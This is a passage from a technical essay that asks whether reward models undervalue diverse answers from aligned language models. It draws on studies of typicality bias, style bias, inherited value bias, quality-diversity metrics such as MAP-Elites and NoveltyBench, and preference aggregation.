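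Disagreement also narrows the range of mean ratings, because an answer's mean can be near 1 or 5 only if people agree about it. The result also depends on how disagreement is measured. Jiang and colleagues describe their findings as consistent across measures, but when disagreement is measured as the share of annotators who didn't choose the most common rating, the reward models' correlation on the 30 most disputed answers is 0.378, which is higher than their correlation on all 750. With only 30 answers, a correlation can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction by chance.

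The objection does not apply to some of the paper's results, because they compare scorers on the same items, so the range of human ratings is the same for every scorer. On the full set of ratings, the correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for the best reward model and 0.08 for the worst. On the full set of pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.05. A fall in mean reward could therefore depend heavily on which reward model a researcher uses.

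More surprisingly, the language models' correlations on the full set of pairs ranged from 0.31 to 0.46, and five of the six reward models fell below that range. A simple measure of a text's probability predicted people's preferences better than most of the models trained to predict them. The pairs are a fairer test of a reward model than the single ratings, because its scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, and the correlations on single ratings mix 50 prompts together.

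The low agreement on all pairs also holds up, although it has more than one possible cause. The answers all came from language models and may have differed little in quality, and people often disagreed about them. To check this with Jiang and colleagues' data, one could split the 25 annotators into two groups and measure how well one group's average rating predicts the other's on each subset. If that correlation falls as far as the reward models' does, the difficulty lies in the answers. One could also report how much the reward rises for each extra point of human rating, since selecting answers by their ratings does not in itself change that slope.

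Showing whether reward models mark down uncommon answers would require a third check. A researcher would compare answers to the same request that people rated equally, and test whether those least like the rest receive lower rewards. Jiang and colleagues report no such test, although their study has the necessary answers, ratings and scores.

### Typicality bias

The language models' success at predicting human preferences suggests that people tend to like probable text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this tendency, which it calls typicality bias, is a major cause of mode collapse. It cites psychological research which found that people like what is familiar and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. If annotators share these habits, preference data will favour conventional answers, and even a reward model that fits the data perfectly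 will favour them too.

Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

r(x, y) = t(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x) + ε(x),

where t is the answer's true quality, π₀ is the reference model, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. The base model's probability for an answer stands in for how typical the answer is. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

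To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B Base was the reference model and 0.65 ± 0.07 when GLM 4.5 Base was.

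Substituting this reward into the optimal policy from the earlier sections shows what the bias does in training. Since exp(α log π₀/β) is the same as π₀ raised to the power α/β, the result is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(t(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among answers of equal true quality, the last factor is the same, so their relative odds depend only on π₀ raised to the power γ. When α is zero, γ is 1 and the answers keep their original odds. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the odds in favour of the more common answer. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7, and an answer that was twice as likely as another of equal quality becomes about 100 times as likely.

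That last figure is too large for real answers, however, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens, the same bias would add 0.057 to γ rather than 5.7, and odds of 2 to 1 would become only about 2.1 to 1. The effect is larger for answers that differ more in typicality. On these estimates, if an answer's tokens are on average about 18% less likely than those of an equally good rival, its reward is about 0.11 lower. With β at 0.1, this cuts its odds against that rival by a further factor of three.

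It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Zhang and colleagues treat correctness as the measure of true quality, but two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and relevance. Well-organised text is easier to predict than muddled text, so part of α may reflect qualities that users want. Controlling for these qualities as well as correctness would probably lower the estimate of α.

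Typicality bias also differs from the other errors in this section because it begins with people. If human annotators prefer conventional text, their ratings will fall along with the rewards when answers become more varied, so comparing the two would not reveal a fault in the reward model. The fall is an artefact only if what annotators choose in a quick comparison differs from what serves users. For example, someone judging a single joke about coffee may well pick the familiar one but not want to hear it ten times.

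Evidence about when collapse occurs only partly supports the theory. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu in which training on demonstrations preserved diversity and training on preference pairs reduced it. This is consistent with a bias in preference data, but also with the sharpening that the training objective produces even without such a bias. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) instead links collapse to instruction-following training, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites experiments in which collapse increased at every stage after pretraining. Annotators' preferences can't explain the collapse that occurs in stages without preference data. Zhang and colleagues accept that collapse has other causes and argue that typicality bias adds to them.

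As a remedy, they propose asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities, and report that this recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing. This shows that the aligned model can still produce the missing answers, but doesn't explain why it stopped giving them. Asking for probabilities may not be necessary, since in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) a plain request for all the answers did about as well. On simple questions with up to 50 answers, the plain request reached 89.8% coverage with GPT-4o, against 84.3% for a version that asked for probabilities. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%.

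### Style

Other studies examine errors that reward models make but people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scorers favour length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness more than people do. For each feature, the researchers used 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. A second rewrite then removed it, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers measured how often the scorers disagreed with the majority.

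Four reward models trained on a version of Liu and colleagues' Skywork data, and three commercial models acting as judges, chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also strongly preferred lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, but disagreement about length was considerably higher. For jargon and vagueness it exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement across all five features was 39.4%.

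The scoring rule makes these rates somewhat too high. Annotators could mark a pair as a tie, but the formula counts a tie as a vote against the exaggerated version. If annotators see no difference and the reward model scores that version slightly higher, the formula records a disagreement.

Part of the preference for lists comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but another reward model picked the preferred answer in most of the pairs that Liu and colleagues assembled. Some of the preference for lists may therefore have passed from one reward model to another.

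These biases matter for diversity when a method changes the style of answers as well as their content. An aligned model usually answers with a list that covers the topic broadly, while a more varied set will include short answers, plain prose and answers that pursue a single specific point. If the scorer rewards length and vagueness more than people do, the mean reward will fall even if people like the new answers just as much. People seem to share the preference for lists, so a fall caused by using fewer of them is less likely to be an error. To separate style from content, a researcher could compare varied and uniform answers of the same length and format. If most of the fall disappeared, style would be the main cause, and human ratings would show how much of it was an error.

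### Values inherited from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the starting model still influences the reward model's scores. They studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Using 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they recorded each reward model's score for every word in its vocabulary. They then compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friendship".

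On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on negative prompts, such as a request for the worst thing ever. The effect sizes were medium by the usual convention. The ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

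The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before any preference training. They also trained their own reward models from both, using identical data and settings for the two models while varying the source and amount of data across runs. The difference appeared repeatedly and persisted through a surprising amount of training.

The same human preferences produced different scores, which is clearer evidence of error in the scorer than typicality bias is. If one reward model scores "love" above "freedom" and another does the reverse, they can't both reflect what the annotators wanted. This kind of error could also penalise uncommon answers. If a reward model tends to give high scores to answers that were probable under its starting model, it has its own typicality bias, on top of any in the annotators.

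Christian and colleagues did not test whether reward models undervalue uncommon answers in general. They used single-word answers and compared two kinds of value, not common and uncommon answers. An answer that is unlikely under Gemma may be common under Llama. Scoring the same varied answers with reward models from both families would show how much the fall in mean reward depends on the starting model, although both might still undervalue answers that are rare for every model.

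### Scoring a model with the reward model that trained it

Some comparisons of quality favour the less diverse model because of how they are designed: researchers evaluate a model with the same reward model they used to train it. Suppose that training finds the best possible policy for its objective. A more varied policy that is no further from the reference model can't have a higher mean reward, even if people prefer its answers, because it would then do better on the objective than the best possible policy.

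Training selects for the reward model's errors along with real quality. Suppose ten answers are equally good, but the reward model adds a random error to each, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will be about 1.54 above the average. A policy that always gives this answer will have a mean reward about 1.54 higher than a policy that gives all ten equally often, entirely because of error. Another reward model with independent errors would show no difference on average. So errors can create an artefact even if they don't systematically penalise uncommon answers, because training makes the overrated answers common.

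Scoring the answers with a second reward model removes this advantage only to the extent that the two models make different errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, half of the 1.54 remains. Real reward models often have correlated errors, since they may share training data, a starting model or annotators with similar habits. Human judges are a better check, although they may share the typicality bias that entered the preference data.

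The study of moral dilemmas has this problem because it used the same judge for training and grading. GX-Chen and colleagues' method for keeping all the good answers did slightly worse than ordinary training when graded by the scorer used in training, but not when graded by a different one. Errors in the training scorer may also explain this difference. The pilot study is less exposed to the problem because Meta did not train Llama-3-8B with the Skywork model, though Skywork's own training data include answers from Llama 3.

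### Checklists for particular tasks

If general reward models produce part of the trade-off, it should shrink when researchers measure quality in another way. In *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) measure quality with checklists suited to the task. They also divide requests into eight categories and define a meaningful difference separately for each. Two solutions to a mathematics problem should agree on the final answer but may use different strategies, while two stories should differ in features such as plot, genre or setting. They report increasing this kind of diversity while maintaining quality, and they question whether the trade-off exists in general.

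This result fits the view that a general reward model penalises harmless differences, but it could also mean that the checklist missed a real loss of quality. A checklist gives the same score to every answer that meets its criteria. If a method replaced excellent answers with adequate ones, a general reward model might give the new answers lower scores while a checklist might not. A detailed checklist can also reward uniformity, as the MoReBench rubric seems to. Human ratings of the same answers would show whether the general reward model scored them too low or the checklist scored them too high.

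### Uncommon answers that deserve low scores

Even if reward models are biased against uncommon answers, many of those answers may be bad. Mistakes, irrelevant remarks and broken sentences are uncommon in an aligned model's output because training has removed them, and a method that restores rare answers may bring some of them back. A reward model that scores all uncommon answers 0.3 too low will underrate the good ones, but ranking the failures last will still be correct.

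Jiang and colleagues' data give this reply some support. People rated improbable answers lower on average, with a correlation of about 0.36 between an answer's probability and its human rating. Some of this may be typicality bias in the annotators, but some probably reflects weaker answers. Correcting a reward model can also go too far. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to stop favouring the five features, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because people did prefer lists.

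A measurement artefact is a more plausible explanation for a small fall in reward than for a large one. The pilot study found a gap of 6.34 between the aligned model and the base model. If that gap is in raw rewards, and if Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α applies on the same scale, typicality bias could explain all of it only if each token in the base model's answers were tens of thousands of times less likely on average. That is not credible, and many of those answers failed to do what the user asked. The gap in training reward between GX-Chen and colleagues' method and ordinary training was only 0.23. On the same assumptions, typicality bias alone would produce that gap if each token were about a third less likely on average. Errors in the reward model that training had exploited could also produce it, even with no difference in typicality.

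## The case that averages over single answers miss the value of diversity

Even a reward model that makes no errors gives ten copies of a good answer the same mean reward as ten different answers of equal quality. But someone looking for gift ideas would get far more from ten different answers. A fall in mean reward can therefore accurately reflect the quality of single answers and still be a poor measure of what users gain from several.

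Most evaluations score single answers. Zhang and colleagues, who created NoveltyBench, examined 67 benchmark papers from two machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. More than 90% judged a model on one answer or on its best answer. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that such benchmarks do not penalize mode collapse, and calls for measures that assess a model's outputs together. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves solutions through repeated variation and selection, had already developed such measures.

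### The best solution in each region

An ordinary search algorithm tries to find the single best solution to a problem. Quality-diversity search instead builds a collection that holds the best solution found of each kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple and widely used version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest. For robot designs, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which creates a grid of regions such as "tall and light", and then works as follows:

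1. It generates some random designs, measures each one and places it in the region that matches its features. If two designs belong in the same region, it keeps the faster one.
2. It picks a filled region at random and makes a modified copy of the design there.
3. It measures the copy and finds its region. The copy takes the place if the region is empty or if the copy is faster than the current occupant.
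4. It repeats the last two steps until it runs out of time or reaches some other limit.

A tall, heavy robot never competes with a short, light one. Mouret and Clune credit this idea to Lehman and Stanley, who pointed out that a single speed contest between bacteria and bears does not help find the fastest bacterium. For a language model, the features might be a story's genre and tone, and the performance measure might be a reward score.

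Researchers describe the resulting collection with several numbers, which can move in opposite directions. Coverage is the share of fillable regions that the search has filled. Mean quality is the average performance over the filled regions. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) uses the QD-score, which adds up the best performance in every region and counts an empty region as zero. The overview *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) allows the mean, median or sum as a summary of performance, with coverage as a separate criterion.

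### How the mean can fall when no solution gets worse

Suppose a search fills four regions with solutions of quality 0.9. It then fills four more with solutions of quality 0.6 and leaves the first four unchanged. Mean quality falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and the QD-score rises from 3.6 to 6.0. The mean falls only because the set now includes more kinds of solution, and the new ones have lower quality. Statisticians call this a composition effect.

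Mouret and Clune use two averages that differ in this way. The first covers only the regions that a search filled. The second covers every region that any search has filled, and counts a zero for each one the search in question missed. If there are eight such regions in the example, the second average rises from 0.45 to 0.75 while the first falls. This simplifies their measures, which divide each solution's performance by the best performance known for its region. In a test on small neural networks, MAP-Elites beat three other methods on both averages, but by much less on the one that ignores empty regions. The paper is a draft with preliminary data.

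Dividing each solution's performance by the best known in its region can also keep the average from falling when lower-scoring regions are added. If the best known performance is 0.6 in the four new regions and 0.9 in the old ones, and every solution matches the best in its region, the average stays at 1. Mean reward has no such adjustment, so if a reward model tends to score short poems below long ones, adding excellent short poems will lower the mean. Users may or may not want the best example of a lower-scoring kind.

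The comparison with a language model is imperfect, because a search can add solutions to its collection without removing any. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so it has to give old answers less often to give new ones more often. Suppose one model gives the four answers of quality 0.9 equally often, and another gives all eight answers equally often. A user who takes one answer from the second model suffers a real loss, because the average quality is 0.75 instead of 0.9.

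The second model can make up for this only when users see several answers. The table shows the expected total quality of the different answers a user sees, counting repeated answers only once.

| Answers sampled | Model with four answers | Model with eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 4.42 |

The more varied model overtakes the first at the fourth answer, but only if the user values every different answer. Someone who samples ten answers and keeps only the highest-quality one will always get 0.9 from the first model and can't do better with the second. The argument for variety therefore holds only if users want several answers, or if their tastes differ enough that some prefer a lower-scoring answer.

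### Filler and quality thresholds

A sum rewards filler. Forty regions filled with solutions of quality 0.1 have a QD-score of 4.0, higher than the 3.6 for four excellent solutions. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025), which replaces the grid with a smooth measure, lists as a desirable property that adding a solution never lowers the score. This makes sense for a collection that a researcher can search, but a user reading answers one by one has to spend time on the bad ones.

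An experiment by Pugh and colleagues shows that very different sets of results can have the same total score. They searched for programs that steer a robot through a maze, and divided the programs into 1,024 regions according to the directions the robot faced along the way. A program that reached the goal earned 1,000 points. Most runs of one version of MAP-Elites ended with a total, called the QD-score, between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but one ended with only 421,000 even though it had filled every region. Many of its programs were poor, and most of those steered the robot around inside a dead end. A run that solved the maze in 421 regions and left the other 603 empty would have had the same score.

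The usual reply to the objection is to measure effective diversity, which counts only the solutions that pass a quality threshold. Branwen suggests a test of this kind using estimation puzzles, such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago. A model would produce many estimates, the tester would discard any that were wrong by more than a factor of a hundred, and the score would depend on how varied the rest were.

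Researchers can also avoid choosing a single threshold by plotting the coverage that remains at every threshold. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this with a curve called an archive profile. In the example with eight regions, all eight pass any threshold up to 0.6, four pass between 0.6 and 0.9, and none pass above that. The area under the curve is 8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 6.0, which is the QD-score. The forty poor solutions would produce a curve that starts high and drops to zero at 0.1, so a reader would see that their total of 4.0 came from many low-quality solutions.

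Neither remedy works if the scores are wrong. If a reward model undervalues uncommon answers, a threshold will remove some of the answers that the measure was meant to count. A sum also needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry rewards lack, so anyone who adds them up first has to choose how good an answer must be to be worth having. Subtracting 0.7 from every score in the example leaves the order of the solutions unchanged, but the four new ones now score −0.1 each, so adding them lowers the sum from 0.8 to 0.4.

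### NoveltyBench and the patient user

NoveltyBench's score accounts for how many answers a user sees. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea from research on search engines, where a user reads down a list of results and may stop at any point. They assume that after each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, which they call the user's patience and set to 0.8. At that setting, 80% of users see a second answer, 41% see a fifth and 13% see a tenth.

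An answer has value only if it differs in substance from all the earlier ones. For k answers, the cumulative utility is

U = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k. Here uᵢ is the grade of answer i, from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The factor pⁱ⁻¹ is the chance that the user gets as far as answer i. The fraction in front makes the weights add up to one, so ten different answers with a grade of 10 earn a utility of 10.

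Suppose one model gives ten equivalent answers, each graded 8. Only the first counts toward cumulative utility, with a weight of 0.2 / (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 0.224, so the total is 1.79. Another model gives ten different answers, each graded 6, and its cumulative utility is 6. The second model has more than three times the cumulative utility of the first, despite its lower mean grade.

Which model has the higher utility depends on p. When p is zero, everyone stops after one answer and the utilities are 8 and 6, the same as the grades. The two models tie when p is about 0.25, which means a quarter of users ask for a second answer and the average user sees about 1.3 answers. Above that value, the more varied model has the higher utility. The example is extreme, because one model always gives the same answer and the other never repeats one.

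Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,100 prompts, with ten answers to each prompt. The smallest Gemma 2 model had the highest utility, but it still scored below 5, far short of 10. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and a utility of 3.27, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers and a utility of 2.36. Llama-3.2-1B gave the largest number of distinct answers (6.74), but its utility was only 2.81, below GPT-4o's, because its answers were poor.

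Under the formula, raising the patience parameter p shifts weight to later answers, which are more likely to be repeats, so expected utility falls for any model that sometimes repeats itself. The change in ranking between larger and smaller models is therefore more informative, though it has exceptions. For example, Llama-3.1-405B gave more distinct answers and had higher utility than the smaller Llama-3.3-70B.

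Some features of the formula are also debatable. The lowest grade is 1 rather than 0, so even filler adds to the utility. Ten different answers with the lowest grade have a utility of 1.0, while ten copies of an answer with a grade of 4 have 0.90. A repeat adds nothing even if it is much better than the first version, whereas MAP-Elites would keep the better one. Zhang and colleagues also assumed the patience of 0.8 rather than measuring it. They say their benchmark doesn't address how much diversity users want, and they call for user studies.

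### Many answers for one user, or one answer each for many

NoveltyBench includes a question about the best car to get in 2023. GPT-4o recommends the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers printed in the paper, while eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars. Zhang and colleagues point out that each person would probably give the same answer if asked again. A model that always recommends one car behaves much like a consistent person, but its users as a group hear far fewer opinions than they would from a group of people.

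This distinction affects how easily users can recover the missing variety. On 100 of the prompts, the researchers kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one. All three models tested this way roughly matched the diversity of the eight people, and two exceeded the people's utility. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original helped only slightly.

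A person who wants several ideas can therefore ask for something different. NoveltyBench's main results probably exaggerate the problem for this person, because they come from separate conversations in which the model can't see its earlier answers. But different users do have separate conversations. If a thousand people each ask once for a car, a business name or an essay topic, none knows what the others received, and none has a reason to ask again.

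### Coverage of human writing

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the range of human writing a model's answers cover. People and models suggested uses for a rope, and listed ten words that were as different from one another as possible. For a third task, Harry Potter fan fiction, the researchers collected human-written passages of 200 to 250 words and had the models write stories of the same length.

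For each task, the researchers split the human responses at random into a reference sample and a held-out sample of equal size, and generated the same number of model responses. Each sample held 2,000 responses, or 500 for the word lists. They converted all the responses into embeddings and counted two as close if the distance between them was below a limit, ε. To set ε, they measured the distance from each reference response to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the reference sample and took the median. They then calculated two measures:

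- **Coverage** is the share of reference human responses that have at least one model response within ε.
- **In-boundary rate** is the share of model responses that have at least one reference human response within ε.

The paper illustrates the measures with a small example about uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing and wearing the rope as a belt. A model's responses are lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Three of the four human responses are close to one of the model's, so its coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three responses are close to a human one, so its in-boundary rate is 2/3.

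Replacing the model's responses with the held-out human ones shows what an equally large sample of human writing would achieve. The table gives averages over 50 random splits and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely words more probable.

| Source | Rope: coverage | Rope: in-boundary | Words: coverage | Words: in-boundary | Fiction: coverage | Fiction: in-boundary |
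|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | .208 | .971 | .220 | .985 | .399 | .973 |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | .495 | .917 | .552 | .969 | .534 | .959 |
| Models, both temperatures | .352 | .944 | .386 | .977 | .467 | .966 |
| Held-out human responses | .889 | .900 | .894 | .930 | .885 | .899 |

The models covered between about a third and a half of the human responses, while the held-out human sample covered almost nine in ten. Generating more text did little to close the gap. On the rope task, 2,000 responses from the best model and temperature covered 62% of the reference sample, about the same as 200 human responses (63%). On the other two tasks, a tenth as many human responses also covered slightly more than the best model's full set. The models were worst at covering unusual human responses, those far from the centre of the reference sample.

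### What the in-boundary rate shows about per-answer scores

Like mean reward, the in-boundary rate is an average over single answers. Each answer counts as in or out by itself, so a model can get a perfect rate by repeating one typical answer. Mistral-Small-24B came close to this on the word lists at the lower temperature. Its in-boundary rate was 1.000 and its coverage was .090, so every list resembled something a person had written, but the lists together covered only 9% of the human ones.

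Raising the temperature more than doubled coverage on the rope and word tasks, but lowered the in-boundary rate on all three tasks. A developer who looked only at the in-boundary rate would conclude that the higher temperature had made the answers worse. Yang and colleagues lean towards this reading when they call the answers outside the boundary "arguably less useful". Yet the held-out human responses had a lower average in-boundary rate than the models had even at the higher temperature, so the same reasoning would make human writing less useful than the models' output.

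The reasoning fails because the rate measures how closely an answer resembles what other people wrote, not how good it is. A brilliant suggestion that nobody else thought of will fall outside the boundary, even though a dull one that many people make will fall inside it. About one in ten human responses also falls outside because the limited reference sample happens to contain nothing similar. Yang and colleagues checked 600 pairs of responses to see whether close embeddings meant similar content, but they state that this check does not validate the in-boundary rate.

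The study therefore shows that a per-answer average can fall while the set of answers as a whole becomes broader and more like human writing. It does not show that mean reward behaves the same way, because the researchers did not score any responses with a reward model. A simple extension would be to score both the human and the model responses with one. If the human responses earned lower rewards, human ratings could then show whether the lower rewards were justified.

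Coverage doesn't measure quality either. The researchers did not select the human responses for merit, so some of those that the models missed may not have been worth producing. In the check on pairs, closeness was also weaker evidence of similarity for fiction than for short answers. Judges called covered human rope responses clearly similar to the nearest model response 77% of the time. For covered fiction, they found a clearly similar theme 52% of the time and clearly similar events 32% of the time.

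Another weakness of the fiction results is that the models wrote complete stories from a short prompt, while the human texts came from a fan-fiction website and were not written for that prompt. This may partly explain why the models more often missed passages with sentence fragments or with characters from outside the series. The study also cannot show that alignment caused the gap, because it includes no base models.

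### Combining different models

If each model covered a different part of the human range, a population could regain some variety by using several models. Yang and colleagues tested this by mixing outputs from all five models at both temperatures while keeping the total number of outputs fixed. The mixture covered slightly more than the best single model on the word lists (.676 against .666), slightly less on fiction, and clearly less on the rope task (.561 against .622). This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that different models tend to give similar answers.

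Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, found a much larger benefit in another setting. They used language models to write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another inside a simulated computer. MAP-Elites sorted the programs into regions by length, lifespan and how much memory they touched. With the same total number of model calls, four different models working together filled 80.6% of the regions, compared with 59.0% for four copies of one model and 63.0% for a single model alone.

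The group of different models also had the highest QD-score, 45.90 against 29.85 for the copies. Dividing each score by coverage shows that the average quality of the group's filled regions was about 13% higher. However, a graph caption in the paper gives the copies the highest QD-score, so the result for coverage is more secure. The models in this experiment also shared their best programs after each round and could build on one another's work, whereas Yang and colleagues pooled independent answers. Differences between models may be more useful when a search process selects and develops their answers.

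### Better stories in a less varied collection

AI help can improve each person's writing while making the group's work less varied. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with access to story ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories by writers with this access more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories were more similar to one another than those people wrote alone.

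Both results can be true because one concerns how good each story is and the other concerns how similar the stories are to each other. An evaluator who reads one story can judge whether it is enjoyable but can't tell that many other writers have produced something similar. Rating single stories more accurately would therefore not reveal the loss of diversity.

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. Suppose that ten writers contribute to an anthology. Each unassisted story is different and is worth 6 to a reader. Each assisted story is worth 7, but they are so alike that a reader gets nothing from a second one. If one writer uses AI, the anthology's total value rises from 60 to 61. If two do, it falls to 55, and if all ten do, it falls to 7. Meanwhile, the mean rating of the stories rises from 6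 to 7, because each writer who switches gets a higher rating. Real assisted stories are much less alike, so the actual loss would be smaller and might not outweigh the gain in quality.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that using the same AI agent improved individual quality and reduced effort, but collective diversity declined as more of the population adopted it. Using more varied agents and letting people work with them in finer detail helped preserve diversity. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) adds that individual incentives may spread uniformity even where people know that it harms the group.

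Other studies have found the same loss of variety, although its size differs greatly. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combined five datasets and found that, in every one, ideas from AI were more similar to one another than ideas from people. The standardised difference ranged from 0.38, which is small by the usual convention, to 5.54, which is very large. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found that human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. These comparisons are between people's work and a model's own output, so they don't measure how much variety is lost when people write with a model's help.

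### Simulated populations

Varied answers don't always come from varied individuals. Suppose two populations of 100 people each choose whether red or blue better fits a word. In the first, 50 people always choose red and 50 always choose blue. In the second, everyone chooses at random each time. Both populations produce about half red and half blue, but people differ from one another only in the first. A count of distinct answers, or any other measure that pools everyone's answers, can't distinguish the two populations.

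*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy et al., 2024) used language models to simulate populations of individuals in two areas where human data were available. It compared the variation within each simulated individual's answers to the variation across the population. No model was as diverse as the human population, and models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than versions trained only to follow instructions. Both versions can do what the prompt asks, so this comparison avoids the pilot study's main weakness.

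The result also shows a limit to how far a higher temperature can improve pluralism. Extra randomness makes each simulated person less consistent, but it doesn't give different people different views. A model could produce a wide range of answers and still fail to represent a population whose members disagree for stable reasons of their own.

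## Whether a lower reward score means that users are worse off

When users disagree, a reward model can fit their choices perfectly and still give the higher score to the answer that serves them worse on average. A method that adds variety may therefore lower the mean reward while leaving users better off. This problem can arise with only two answers, and it is separate from any bias against uncommon answers of equal quality.

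Suppose that 60% of users value answer A at 0.7 and answer B at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Most users slightly prefer A, but its average utility is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, while that of B is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76.

Preference data record users' choices but not these values. A common assumption is that each user has a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B with probability σ(κ(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that user's utility. κ sets how closely choices follow utilities. When κ is zero, users choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose what they value more. With κ at 40, users in the majority choose A 98% of the time and the others almost never do, so users choose A in 59% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A higher than B by log(0.589/0.411), or 0.36. If a developer changes a model that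 always gives A into one that gives A and B equally often, the mean reward falls by 0.18, but average utility rises from 0.42 to 0.59.

### Win rates and strength of preference

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general result behind this example. If annotators compare randomly chosen pairs and the data are unlimited, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer on the list. The result follows from the training loss, which is lowest when the predicted number of wins for every answer a matches the actual number:

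Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b).

Both sums run over all answers b, and an answer counts as tied with itself. The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if users always choose what they value more, the Borda count of an answer is its average percentile across users' rankings of all the answers. In a choice between two answers, A and B, a user who finds A worthless and a user who finds it slightly worse than B both rank it last, so their opinions have the same effect on the reward. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which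 is a small convenience to most users but a serious loss to those who need the money.

The ranking also depends on which other answers annotators see. Suppose the comparisons in the two-group example include a third answer, C, which every user values at 0.1 less than B. A beats B in 59% of comparisons and C in 60%, so its average is 59%. B beats A in 41% but beats C in 98%, so its average is 70%. B now gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

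Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rewards rank answers by average utility even when people disagree, if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer, under a mild further condition. The example breaks the same-distribution requirement because opinions about A differ much more than opinions about B.

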